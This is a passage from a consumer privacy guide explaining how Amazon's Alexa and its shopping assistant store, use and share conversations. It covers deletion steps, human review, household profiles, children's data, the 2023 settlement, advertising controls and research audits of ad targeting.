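Amazon gives remembering customers' preferences as one of its reasons for keeping these records. Deleting the conversation about Sam's dinner therefore need not remove the preference that Amazon learned from it, and the store could suggest gluten-free crackers after the transcript has gone. To remove both the conversation and the preference:

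1. Take a screenshot of the entry in About You, and note which conversations could have produced it.
2. Delete all of those chats from the Alexa history, including any in the store.
3. Delete related notes, attachments, reminders and list items.
4. Wait until the chats have disappeared from the history, then remove the entry from About You.
5. Look at About You again a week later.

Deleting the chats before the entry matters because Amazon may still use a chat while processing its deletion, and its systems might recreate an entry that was removed first. Someone who shares a screen may want to remove an embarrassing entry immediately, and can do so if they check that it hasn't reappeared once the chats are gone.

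For the last step, reading the page is safer than asking the assistant, because asking about Sam's diet would start a new chat about it. If gluten-free products keep appearing even though the page is clear, the most likely remaining sources are orders and searches.

### Training and human review

Amazon uses people's interactions with Alexa to train its machine learning models. The company says it needs examples from many customers to handle different accents, vocabularies and noisy rooms. As part of this work, employees or other reviewers look at what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions. A reviewer might notice that Alexa misheard "Austin" as "Boston" in a question about the weather.

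Reviewers may also judge whether a reply was "accurate, appropriate, and properly personalized". They would probably need to see some of the details behind the personalisation to judge it, but Amazon does not explain what reviewers see. It also does not give the size of the sample, and a tiny share of a very large number of requests could be many conversations.

Amazon made human review of voice recordings optional after complaints. According to *Amazon considers tighter privacy controls after complaints*, a summary by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Amazon considered opting everyone out automatically but decided against it because it regarded the reviews as "critically important to making Alexa better". Instead, it let customers opt out themselves, so the recordings of those who do nothing can still be reviewed.

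Customers can currently manage the use of their voice recordings to improve services and develop new features in the Alexa app, under **More** > **Alexa Privacy** > **Manage Your Alexa Data**. Amazon presents this setting as one of the safeguards around human review, so it appears to govern both training and review.

Amazon describes this setting as covering voice recordings and describes no equivalent for transcripts or typed requests. Someone who only types to the shopping assistant has no recordings to protect, and someone who speaks in the shopping app leaves only a transcript. Choosing not to save recordings doesn't prevent Amazon from using the text either, since Amazon keeps it for 30 days, partly to improve its services. The practical way to protect text is to delete chats soon after they end, though Amazon may already have used them.

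| Aim | Setting | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Keep recordings out of training and human review | Turn off their use under **Manage Your Alexa Data** | Use of transcripts and typed requests |
| Keep no recordings | Choose not to save them | Text for at least 30 days |
| Limit the use of text | Delete chats promptly | Systems already trained on it; feedback copies |

Customers cannot easily check whether these settings work. They can reopen the app to confirm that a choice is still saved, but the Alexa history does not show whether a person has reviewed an entry or whether it has been used to train a model.

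### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could keep their recordings out of Amazon's cloud with a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process the audio itself. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that Amazon explained the withdrawal in an email to the setting's users, saying it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that rely on cloud processing. Amazon automatically switched those users to "Don't save recordings".

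Amazon also said that less than 0.03% of its customers used the option. This is weak evidence that people did not want it, because many Echo owners could never have turned it on. The option worked on only three models, and only in the United States with the device set to English.

Critics objected to people losing a choice they had already made. The writer Cory Doctorow called the change "extraordinarily sleazy" on his site Pluralistic, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Amazon annihilates Alexa privacy settings, turns on continuous, nonconsensual audio uploading*. The headline's "continuous" is misleading, because an Echo normally sends audio only after it detects the wake word or someone presses a button, but Doctorow was right that the change overrode an earlier refusal.

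Australian researchers worried that many people would not notice Amazon's new Alexa policy. Daniel Angus, a professor who studies automated decision-making, said in a radio interview that customers could still opt out of having their recordings saved, but only if they gave up some personalisation (ADM+S Centre, *Amazon's new Alexa policy sparks privacy concerns*, 2025).

Amazon had lost more than $25 billion on Alexa devices between 2017 and 2021, and Reid expected it to make money as an intermediary between buyers and sellers. An assistant that books and buys for people needs a detailed profile of them, and she argued that voice ID and spoken commands help Amazon link preferences to a particular person. Alexa for Shopping, which launched about a year after her analysis, uses conversations in much the same way.

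The old setting protected less than its name suggested. Devices using it still sent Amazon a text transcript of each command, technology reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy explained, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*. For shopping, the words matter most, since a transcript of "Sam can't eat gluten" reveals the same dietary restriction as a recording. The setting did keep Amazon from receiving the sound of people's voices and any background noise, and users had reason to value that.

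Pressing the microphone button on an Echo gives the strongest protection among the current options because it disconnects power to the microphones. The speaker then can't take voice requests until someone presses the button again. Local Voice Control lets some devices switch lights on and off without an internet connection, but it still sends the recordings to Amazon when the connection returns. Reid suggests Home Assistant Voice Preview, a device from another maker that can process speech at home, but warns that it does less than Alexa and suits people who enjoy tinkering.

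### The 2023 case over children's recordings

Customers have had reason to doubt Amazon's promises about deletion. On 31 May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over how Alexa handled children's recordings and users' requests to delete data. Amazon settled for $25 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that, until mid-2019, Amazon deleted Alexa voice recordings on request but kept the transcripts in other storage and used them to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the app, which suggested to customers that the recording and the transcript had both been deleted.

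Amazon's account from that summer is consistent with part of this. Engadget's *Amazon keeps Alexa transcripts unless you manually delete them* (2019) reported that Amazon told Senator Chris Coons in a letter that deleting a recording erased the transcript from Alexa's "primary storage systems", and that it was still working to make sure none remained in its other systems. Amazon also told him that it kept some records of what Alexa had done for a customer, an exception to deletion that still applies today.

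The government made further allegations:

- **Indefinite storage.** Amazon kept children's recordings without limit by default, although US law allows companies to keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.
- **Staff access.** Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 employees could reach users' recordings, and about half of them had no business need to.
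- **Location data.** Amazon found in February 2018 that it was not deleting all the location data people had asked it to delete. It wrongly treated the problem as fixed that October, and further failures came to light until early 2022.

Amazon introduced the 3-month and 18-month settings in September 2019, two months after the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sent its first formal demand for information. The government still objected that Amazon kept everything by default.

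Besides imposing the penalty, the court order requires Amazon to delete voice information and location data when users ask, and children's personal information when a parent asks. Amazon must tell people about its practices and must not mislead them about what data it keeps, who can access it or what it deletes. It must also delete children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The law firm Willkie (2023) notes that Amazon had six months to set up a process for finding these profiles and must delete the child's data within 90 days.

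The order also bars Amazon from using voice data to create or improve any "data product" once a customer has asked for that data to be deleted. The FTC's *Amazon Proposed Stipulated Order* defines the term to include inferences drawn from the data. If the woman deletes her recording about Sam's diet, the order appears to bar Amazon from inferring a new preference from it later. It is less clear whether Amazon must also erase a preference it had already saved, and its current privacy page implies that it may keep some.

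The government's summaries of the order list voice, location and children's information, but not adults' typed chats with the shopping assistant. Customers who type may therefore have to rely on Amazon's deletion policy or the privacy laws where they live.

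## Keeping members of a household apart

A store account usually belongs to one buyer, but an Echo picks up the voice of anyone in the room. The Express Tribune described one reporter's data file from Amazon, which held more than 90,000 Alexa recordings of family members from December 2017 to June 2021, about 70 a day. They included the names of the reporter's young children and their favourite songs. Now that the store can use conversations from home, such remarks could also affect what it recommends to the account holder.

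Amazon ties the assistant's memory to the logged-in profile. It is clear whose profile that is on a phone, but people don't log in to a kitchen speaker before asking it a question, so Alexa has to recognise the person or fall back on a default.

### Profiles for shopping and for Alexa

One account can have up to six shopping profiles, including the account holder's, according to Amazon's *Add a Shopping Profile*. To add one in the app, customers tap the human icon in the bottom bar, then the photo, then **Add Profile**. Amazon bases each profile's recommendations on that person's searches and browsing.

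Amazon first offers any profiles that already exist on the account for Alexa or Prime Video. It suggests reusing one so that recommendations can draw on everything the person does at Amazon. Someone who wants less of this data combined could create a separate shopping profile, though Amazon does not promise that this will stop the store from using Alexa conversations.

Amazon's *What are Shopping Profiles?* warns that shopping profiles add no privacy, because everyone who shares the account can still see its payment methods, addresses and order history.

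Alexa profiles give each person their own calendar, reminders and other personal content on an Echo, but only if the profiles are on the account that the Echo uses. According to Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?*, the device does not provide a personalized experience for people whose profiles are on another account, even if the two accounts are linked through Amazon Family, the company's program for sharing benefits within a household.

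An Echo's owner can invite other adults to create profiles on its account without giving them the password. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* explains that these members can manage the devices and the voice purchasing settings, but cannot use the invitation to open the owner's other Amazon apps. This lets a couple share a speaker while keeping separate store accounts.

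### How Alexa decides who is speaking

| Method | How it identifies a person | Data it needs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | By the active profile in the app or on the website | Account details | Anyone using the phone counts as that person |
| Voice ID | By comparing speech with a model of the person's voice | Voice recordings and an acoustic model | Alexa may treat the speaker as the account holder |
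| Visual ID | By comparing a face with those it has learned | Images of the face and a numeric description | The person may not see their own content |
| Phone ID | By detecting the person's phone near an Echo | A signal from the phone | A phone left in the kitchen could suggest that its owner is there |

People can create a voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise their voice, by reading phrases aloud or during a conversation. Amazon stores the acoustic model of the voice in its cloud, updates it over time and deletes it if Alexa has not recognised the voice for 18 months. Deleting a voice ID also deletes the training phrases, but recordings from a conversation remain in the Alexa history until someone deletes them there. To create a voice ID, a family member opens **More > Settings > Your Profile & Family** in the Alexa app, selects their profile and chooses **Set Up Voice ID**, according to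 Amazon's *Help a Family Member Create an Alexa Voice ID*.

**Visual ID** is off by default and works on certain Echo Show models with cameras. The device itself does the face recognition, according to Amazon's *What Is Visual ID on Echo Show?* According to an older Amazon Science account, the images and numeric descriptions stay on the device. The Show may still send a signal to the cloud when it detects a familiar face, so that Alexa can display that person's reminders. Recognition can fail in a dark room or when the person is standing at an angle. Customers can delete their visual ID and its images at any time, and Amazon deletes it after 18 months without a match.

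Amazon's FAQs do not explain whose profile Alexa uses when it fails to recognise an adult. GearBrain's *Alexa Voice Profile features and security* reports that, without voice profiles, Alexa answers everyone as if they were the person who first set it up. If that is still true, Alexa would treat a visitor's question about baby clothes as the account holder's.

Even when Alexa recognises who is speaking, it may not keep that person's shopping recommendations separate. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists calendars, messages, music and reminders among the things voice ID personalises, but the only shopping function it lists is a limit on who can place orders. Amazon does not say there whether Alexa saves a recognised person's shopping conversation under their own profile, though that would make sense.

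To test whether Alexa can tell members of a household apart, someone other than the account holder can ask the Echo "Alexa, who am I?", a check that My Automated Palace's *What To Do When Alexa Thinks Your Voice Is Someone Else’s?* recommends. The same person can then ask about an unusual but harmless product, such as accordion straps. Filtering the Alexa history by profile should show whose name the request is under. The test is worth repeating from across the room with a tap running, since one success in a quiet kitchen does not show that recognition is reliable.

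### What everyone still shares

Before the merged assistant launched, Amanda Caswell's 10-year-old son said "Show recent orders" to Alexa+. Without asking for a password or code, it displayed the birthday presents she had bought him and began reading out the list, she wrote in *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* (Tom's Guide).

Caswell recommends turning off product titles in notifications, setting up voice profiles, and either disabling voice purchasing or requiring a code for it. The notification setting controls announcements and the purchasing settings control new orders, so neither clearly stops Alexa from answering a question about past orders. Voice profiles might help, but she does not report testing them. Parents can check by having someone else ask Alexa about past orders when the children are out.

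Amazon warns that anything customers ask Alexa+ to remember may be accessible to anyone using their devices. If a customer asks it to remember that a bike is in the garage, for example, others in the household may be able to find that out. Customers can review these notes under **More > Alexa Privacy** in the Alexa app.

Separate adult accounts keep orders more private. Consumer Reports' *How to Hide Your Amazon Gift Orders* says two adults can share Prime benefits while keeping their recommendations, purchase histories and delivery notifications private from each other. But adults whose accounts are linked through Amazon Family can use each other's payment methods and share shopping lists, and an Echo may announce notifications meant for the other person. To stop these announcements, each adult can turn off **Received from Linked Accounts** or **Send to Linked Accounts** under **Notifications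 Preferences** in the Alexa app.

Separate accounts make the speaker harder to personalise, because Alexa+ cannot switch between accounts. Amazon suggests that either every adult in the family upgrade to Alexa+ or the household move all its devices to one account and create a profile for each person. Sharing one account lets Alexa tell people apart, but it also lets the account holder read their conversation history.

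### A birthday present discussed in the kitchen

Suppose Priya and Leo share a kitchen Echo registered to Leo's account. Priya asks it to compare espresso machines for Leo's birthday. A week later, Leo asks the shopping app for kitchen ideas, and it suggests an espresso machine. This could happen if Alexa treated Priya's question as Leo's and the store then used the conversation to choose suggestions for him.

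| Household setup | Whose profile probably gets the conversation | What Leo could see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account, one profile | The shared one | Recommendations and the order |
| Shared account, two profiles, Alexa does not recognise Priya | Leo's | Recommendations and the order |
| Shared account, two profiles, Alexa recognises Priya | Priya's | The order; recommendations are less likely |
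| Separate accounts, Priya has no profile on Leo's | Leo's | Recommendations, but not her order |
| Separate accounts, Priya has a voice ID on Leo's | Priya's profile on Leo's account | The chat in his Alexa history; recommendations are less likely |
| Separate accounts, Priya asks in her own shopping app | Priya's | Perhaps a delivery notification |

None of the settings Amazon describes is certain to prevent the recommendation. Voice ID comes closest, if it recognises Priya and keeps her shopping context separate. Priya's safest choice is to research and buy the machine in the shopping app on her own account. If she has already asked the Echo about the machine, she can get the chat deleted from the Alexa history, but Leo may have seen it by then.

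Other settings reduce the chance that a delivery will spoil the surprise. In the Alexa app, under **More > Settings > Notifications > Amazon Shopping**, customers can stop Alexa from saying or showing item titles in delivery updates. Android Central's *How to keep Alexa from ruining your Christmas surprises* describes another switch for items in the cart that the customer has marked as gifts, or that might be gifts during major holidays. If the couple shares an account, Priya can archive the order on a computer to remove it from the main order list, but Leo could still find it under **Archived Orders**.

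### Follow Up Mode and guests

Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode when a customer joins Alexa+, and it stays on if the customer later leaves. The mode works in the Alexa app and on compatible Echo devices. On some Echo Shows, a person facing the screen can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word.

The privacy risk comes just after Alexa answers. Suppose Leo asks for the weather, hears the forecast, then turns to his sister and says, "You should see a doctor about that knee." Alexa may take this as a follow-up request and send the recording to Amazon. The remark about his sister's health could then appear in Leo's history as part of his conversation with Alexa. A light or other visual signal shows when the device is listening, but people facing each other may not notice it.

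Saying "Turn off Follow-Up Mode" is the quickest way to disable it. Amazon's *Turn Follow Up Mode On or Off* also gives these routes:

- **On an Echo Show:** **Settings > Alexa > Follow-Up Mode**.
- **In the Alexa app:** **Devices**, then the device, then **Device Settings > Follow-Up Mode**.

Turning the mode off in the app affects one device at a time, so a family with several Echos needs to check each one. To test the change, someone can ask a question, wait for the answer and then ask another without the wake word. The Echo should not respond to the second question. Turning the mode off does not delete earlier recordings.

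Guests have less control than members of the household. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), the account holder accepts the terms on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa under the account. A guest may not know this, and cannot open the history to delete a request without the host's help. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* explains that Alexa+ also asks questions to learn people's preferences. A guest who answers one about food could therefore add to Alexa's information about the host. A host can tell guests about the speaker when they arrive, or turn off its microphones for the evening.

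### Children and teenagers

Amazon Kids on Alexa is a version of Alexa for children, with parental controls and no voice purchasing from Amazon. Parents can turn it on for a whole device, which then treats every user as a child. Or they can create a voice ID for a child, so that a shared Echo switches to the children's version when it recognises that child's voice.

Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may not always recognise a child's voice. When it doesn't, the child gets the ordinary version without parental controls. Turning on Amazon Kids for the device is therefore safer for an Echo in a child's bedroom, but impractical for one in a kitchen where adults also use it.

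**Parental consent.** US law requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information online from children under 13. Amazon asks for it when a parent sets up Amazon Kids or a child's voice ID, and parents can change their decision on the **Manage Parental Consent** page. With permission, Amazon may use the child's information to personalize recommendations and improve its services, according to Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026). Without it, Amazon may still process a child's voice to provide some Alexa features for children, but says it will not store the recordings.

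Amazon can keep these promises only if it knows the user is a child. If a girl tells the kitchen Echo that she loves axolotls and Alexa mistakes her for her father, it could add axolotls to his interests. Parents have reason to check, since the government brought a case against Amazon in 2023 over children's recordings. They can look for such requests in the Alexa history and see a child's Amazon Kids activity in the Parent Dashboard at parents.amazon.com.

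Outside Amazon Kids, Alexa allows purchases by default, using the account's usual payment method and address. Parents can turn off voice purchasing or require a code in the Alexa app, under **More > Settings > Account Settings > Voice Purchasing**. Because the buyer says the code aloud, a child who overhears it can use it. Parents can also use Voice ID to accept orders only from household members whom Alexa recognises.

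Amazon says these limits apply to voice purchases. Children can also tap an Echo Show's screen, which now gives access to the full store, so parents may want to check whether a child would have to enter anything before reaching the final purchase button. By default, a parent must approve purchases through kid skills, which are apps for children under 13.

Teenagers have fewer special protections than younger children. Amazon's children's disclosure and parental consent rules cover only children under 13. In some places, Amazon may prompt people aged 13 to 17 to create a teen shopping profile when they log in to an existing account, but they cannot create one without that prompt. According to an older Android Authority guide, teenagers with their own login in a family group need a parent's approval to buy, while children 12 and under cannot shop at all. If a teenager uses a parent's login,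 their orders and searches appear under the parent's name.

Amazon saves information about users' family members, so a parent's profile can include details about a child who has never used Alexa.

Amazon's children's disclosure covers information it collects *from* children. An entry such as "has a son, 8, who likes football" may come from the parent's remarks or orders, so withdrawing consent for the child's profile may not remove it. The parent can also check About You in their own shopping profile. Relatives' accounts may have similar entries, such as the nephew's birthday in Amazon's launch example, and the child's parents would have to ask the relatives to delete them.

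## Limiting advertising and sharing with other companies

Amazon sells advertising in many of the places where it makes recommendations, including the assistant's answers. Customers can turn off ads based on their interests, but they have to do so separately for the store and for Alexa, and they will still see ads.

### Recommendations, interest-based ads and sponsored prompts

Suppose a parent is shopping for a lamp for a child's bedroom. Amazon suggests one shaped like a dinosaur because the parent has bought several dinosaur books. This is a personalised recommendation, and no advertiser pays for it. A night light appears next to it, in a space its maker has paid for. If Amazon picked that ad because the parent has been browsing children's furniture, it is an interest-based ad. A question further down, such as "Is this lamp bright enough for reading?", opens a chat about an advertised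 lamp. This is a sponsored prompt, and the advertiser pays when the parent clicks it.

The assistant's answers can contain ads too. When Amazon brought product ads to Alexa+ on the Echo Show, it told advertisers that customers who asked for recommendations would receive "a mix of organic and sponsored options". A product may therefore appear in an answer because a company paid for it.

Ads on an Echo Show have the word "Sponsored" at the bottom of the screen, according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*. This label is the best sign of an ad because Amazon also describes its ads as "recommendations". Customers can't turn the ads off, but they can swipe past one or hide it for 30 days. Home screen items without the label, such as Your Frequent Orders, have separate settings.

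### How sponsored prompts work

Amazon let advertisers try sponsored prompts for free from 11 November 2025 and began charging for them in the United States on 25 March 2026. The prompts appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking one opens a chat with the assistant or shows an answer on the same page.

Amazon's AI, rather than advertisers, writes the prompts using the product's page, the brand's own section of the store, data from the ad campaign and other information, according to Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). Amazon enrols existing campaigns automatically, but advertisers can pause any prompt they do not want. Advertisers do not bid separately for prompts, so the cost of a click depends on their bid for the ordinary ad (PPC Land, 2026).

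The prompts draw on the seller's own material, so they are probably weighted towards questions with answers that favour the product. A customer who opens one can get a more balanced picture by asking what reviewers complain about most.

Few people seem to have clicked the prompts at first. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Rufus Chatbot Ads Are Generating Data but Driving Minimal Sales* (2026) reported that one large seller had received 88 clicks on prompts since January, compared with 500,000 on all its other Amazon ads. A click on a prompt cost about 31 cents, while a click on a traditional ad cost 50 to 70 cents. These results come from one seller and predate the May merger, which gave the assistant a more prominent place in the search bar.

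In June, Amazon began running similar ads on other companies' websites. People can use the ad to ask Alexa about a product, and the assistant remembers the conversation if they return, according to Shopifreaks (2026), which cited the trade publication Adweek. Anyone who has used such an ad can check whether the conversation appears in their Alexa history.

### Whether conversations and saved details inform ads

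Conversations with Alexa can affect which ads customers get, even when they haven't tried to buy anything. Amazon writes in its Alexa FAQs that customers who ask Alexa to order paper towels, or ask it for recipe ideas, might then see or hear ads for cleaning products or cooking utensils.

Ads in the assistant can also depend on the current conversation. Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes a customer asking for the best lamp for a child's room as a "fundamentally engaging advertising moment". It adds that shopping, browsing and purchase signals help make the ads relevant.

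Amazon has been less clear about whether older conversations influence ads. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a customer who sees an ad for Papa Johns on an Echo Show and starts an order. Alexa suggests a large pepperoni pizza based on the customer's favourite toppings from past conversations. Those conversations shape the order after the ad has appeared, and Amazon does not claim that they determined who saw the ad. In another example, someone who constantly asks Alexa for music sees ads for concerts by artists they may like. This implies that listening requests influence the choice of ad, but Amazon does not say so.

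| Information about the customer | Has Amazon said that it informs ads? |
|---|---|
| The conversation in progress | Yes, for ads inside the assistant |
| Earlier requests to Alexa | Yes, for interest-based ads; not for sponsored prompts |
| Shopping, browsing and purchases | Yes |
| Details saved in About You | No statement either way |

In April, PPC Land noted that Amazon had not disclosed whether advertisers could use the descriptions customers write about themselves. Amazon's later post on About You does not mention advertising. Sponsored prompts follow their campaign's targeting, so personal data could affect who sees a prompt even if it doesn't affect the wording.

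Removing "has a baby" from About You therefore may not stop ads for nappies. Amazon could still choose them because of an order for baby wipes or a question to the kitchen Echo.

### Turning off interest-based ads

Customers can opt out of the store's interest-based ads on Amazon's Advertising Preferences page. When researchers used the page in 2024, it also let customers delete their personal information from Amazon's ad systems. It makes sense to do both, because opting out affects the ads Amazon shows from then on, while deletion applies to data it has already collected for advertising.

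Alexa's settings are in the Alexa app:

1. Select **More > Alexa Privacy > Manage Your Alexa Data**.
2. Turn off **Receive interest-based ads delivered by Amazon on Alexa**.
3. Return to **Alexa Privacy** and open **Manage Skill Permissions and Ad Preferences**.
4. Tell outside developers and content providers not to use advertising IDs for interest-based ads or profiles.
5. Reset the advertising IDs.

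An advertising ID is a code that lets a company recognise a customer without using a name. Amazon gives each developer or content provider, such as a radio service, a different ID for each device the customer uses. A household that uses three skills on two Echos would have six IDs. Having separate IDs makes it harder for developers to combine their records by comparing them. Resetting the IDs should prevent a developer from linking new activity to the old ID, but it does not erase what the developer has already stored.

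| Control | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Store's ad setting | Amazon's ads stop reflecting the customer's interests | Other ads; recommendations |
| Alexa's ad setting | The same, for Amazon's ads on Alexa | Other ads; recommendations; ads in Amazon Music and on Fire TV |
| Deleting advertising data | Removes personal information from Amazon's ad systems | Orders and conversations, which have their own controls |
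| Preference for outside companies | Tells them not to target ads or build advertising profiles | Use of IDs to detect fraud and limit repeated ads |
| Resetting advertising IDs | Replaces the codes | Records under the old codes |

The exception for Amazon Music and Fire TV applies even when the customer controls them through Alexa. Someone who has turned off the Alexa setting may still hear an interest-based ad after asking an Echo to play a station on Amazon Music.

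Alexa for Shopping is part of Alexa but works inside Amazon's store. Amazon does not explain which of the two settings covers its ads, so customers should turn off both. Even then, customers who ask about lamps might see an ad for lamps, because Amazon can choose it from the question alone.

People who don't mind most interest-based ads can exclude a single purchase from them instead. According to Amazon's help page for the Echo Show, customers can do this in Improve Your Recommendations, which also excludes items from recommendations. For example, someone who once bought a medical product could use this to avoid seeing ads for it on a kitchen screen.

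These settings cover Amazon's own ads and the companies that receive Alexa's advertising IDs. For ads from other companies, Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads* refers customers to the opt-out pages of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group. Phones may have their own advertising limits, which Amazon's settings do not override.

To check whether a setting works, a customer can reopen each settings page to confirm the choice, then watch for a few weeks to see whether ads still match recent purchases. The number of ads may stay the same even if the setting works. The data that customers can request from Amazon provides a better check. In 2024 it included a file recording the customer's advertising choices and another listing the interests Amazon had assigned to them.

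### The Echo advertising audit

Outside researchers first tested the link between Echo use and advertising on a large scale several years before Alexa for Shopping existed. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) released their results in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* in April 2022 and published the final version in October 2023. They created nine personas, or fictional customers, with interests such as fashion, pets and dating. Each had its own Amazon account and Echo. For each persona, they installed 50 popular skills and had a computer speak sample requests to the Echo. A tenth account with an unused Echo served as a control.

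The researchers then visited websites while logged in to each persona's Amazon account and recorded the ads. They also recorded what advertisers bid for the space, since advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about the visitor. They did not measure ads on the Echos themselves.

Installing the skills made no clear difference to bids, but after the skills were used, bids were significantly higher than the control's for six of the nine personas: connected cars, dating, fashion, pets, religion and navigation. For fashion, the average bid was about 2.6 times the control's.

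The audit's six statistically significant results are better evidence than its best-known finding, that bids were up to 30 times higher. That figure compares the largest bids for the health and fitness persona with the control's average bid. The health persona's average was only about twice the control's, and the overall difference between their bids was not statistically significant.

Iqbal and colleagues requested the accounts' data from Amazon and found that the company had inferred advertising interests for three personas. The fashion persona's interests included "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care". The ads were harder to interpret. The health persona, which had used a skill about air quality, received an ad for a dehumidifier seven times. But only the religion persona received ads for Amazon's own Wi-Fi routers, which have no obvious connection with religion. It received them 12 times.

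The researchers also found that 41 advertising companies had matched their cookies with Amazon's and then with those of 247 other companies. Cookies are small files that identify a browser, and matching them lets companies recognise the same visitor. The researchers saw the advertising companies send their cookie identifiers to Amazon but did not see Amazon send its own, so Input's *I'm Listening* went further than the evidence when it reported that Amazon's data had been shared with at least 41 ad companies. Any sharing of what people had said to an Echo would have happened between the companies' servers, where the researchers could not observe it.

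Amazon confirmed part of the study's finding. A spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement that Input quoted, that if a customer asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may inform ads on Amazon and elsewhere. Amazon also questioned the study's accuracy, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022). After the study appeared, Amazon added a statement to its Alexa pages that it uses Echo interactions to target ads.

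Two customers sued Amazon in June 2022 over its use of Alexa recordings for advertising, partly on the basis of the audit. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit on 16 May 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Lawsuit Over Advertising Use of Alexa Recordings* (2024). MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting* reported that the judges found Amazon had disclosed the practice in its privacy notice. Iqbal and colleagues had read the same notice and found no clear statement that Amazon used Echo interactions this way, so ordinary customers might easily have missed the disclosure too.

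### A newer audit of ordinary requests

The 2022 audit used skills, so it did not show what happens when people talk to Alexa directly. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this with seven personas and ten new Amazon accounts for each. Some requests were commands, such as adding an item to a shopping list, and others were general questions on the same subjects. The researchers then requested each account's data to see whether Amazon had assigned the expected interest.

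Every account that received commands got the expected label, after 7.7 days on average. General questions produced no labels. Requests typed on Amazon's website had the same effect as spoken commands and took about as long, so speaking to an Echo instead did not protect users from advertising profiling.

These experiments are weak evidence that questions are still harmless. They took place before Alexa+, and Amazon's own example now describes recipe ideas leading to ads for cooking utensils. The researchers could also see only the labels that Amazon disclosed. Nobody appears to have repeated the test since the store's assistant and Alexa began to share a memory.

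Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested Amazon's controls. They turned off interest-based ads and deleted the accounts' advertising data, and for the next four weeks the ads were generic. Because they took both steps together, it is unclear whether either would have been enough alone. They found no way to correct or remove individual labels, so a customer whom Amazon had wrongly labelled as interested in pet supplies had to opt out entirely or put up with the ads.

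People who request their data the day after a conversation may see no new interests because Amazon has not added them yet. Waiting at least two weeks is safer.

### What outside companies receive

Amazon's *Privacy Notice* states that the company is "not in the business of selling our customers' personal information". It does share information when a customer uses another company's service through Amazon. Advertisers can also learn about a customer who clicks an ad, even if Amazon does not give them the customer's name. For example, a record label that aims an ad at people who browsed for classical music can assume that anyone who clicks it is one of them.

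**Developers of Alexa+ skills** can receive information from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, when a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, Alexa may send the skill details of previous discussions about snorkelling gear and beach destinations, along with the customer's taste in music. The music company can then learn where the customer might be going and what they plan to do there.

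Amazon says it does not share personal information with skill developers by default. The snorkelling example suggests that "personal information" here means details such as a name or email address, which customers must give permission to share. Developers may receive the text of a request but not the recording. If a customer doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send the request to several skills before choosing one, so naming the skill can reduce the number of companies that receive the request.

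Customers can withdraw permissions under **More > Alexa Privacy > Manage Skill Permissions and Ad Preferences**. Alexa+ users can manage some other skills under **More > Settings > Manage Alexa+ Services**. Amazon's FAQs do not describe a setting that lets customers keep a skill but stop Alexa from giving it context. Someone who wants a playlist without mentioning the holiday can make it in the music company's own app.

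It can be hard to find out what a developer does with the information. Iqbal and colleagues found working links to privacy policies for only 188 of the 450 skills they tested, and 129 of those policies mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon. Some developers may have improved since then, but it is worth looking for a policy before enabling a skill that handles health, money or travel.

**Outside stores** receive the customer details they need to fill an order. Amazon's search results can include products from these stores. **Shop Direct** sends the customer to the store's own website to buy the product. Amazon says that with **Buy for Me**, its AI places the order on that website and gives the store the customer's encrypted name, address and payment details. Encryption protects the details in transit, but the store must be able to read the address to ship the order.

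When Amazon places an order at another store for a customer, the store may not get the customer's usual email address. AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, a newsletter, described a merchant who received orders from addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Amazon says it cannot see the customer's previous or separate orders at the other store, though it knows about the one it placed.

That merchant had not known her products were on Amazon, and many other small businesses reported the same. The listings can also confuse shoppers, because although Amazon labels these products as coming from other brands, merchants told Modern Retail (2026) that the listings can look like ordinary Amazon pages. Customers who want to deal with only one company can check the button before they buy. Deleting a conversation about the order from the Alexa history will not delete the outside store's record of the sale.

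### Whether personal data changes the price

Individualised pricing means charging people different prices for the same product based on data about them. It differs from changing which products they see, although both can affect what they spend.

Suppose Dana and Omar both search for a blender, and Amazon shows Dana a $40 model first and Omar an $80 one. If both see the cheaper blender listed at $40, Amazon has personalised the order of the products but not the price. If Omar sees it listed at $44 because of something Amazon knows about him, that is individualised pricing. The order matters more in this example because it could lead Omar to spend an extra $40, while the higher price would add only $4.

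Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to a customer's profile. The price may have changed between visits, or two shoppers may be looking at different sellers. One shopper may also have a Prime discount or a coupon.

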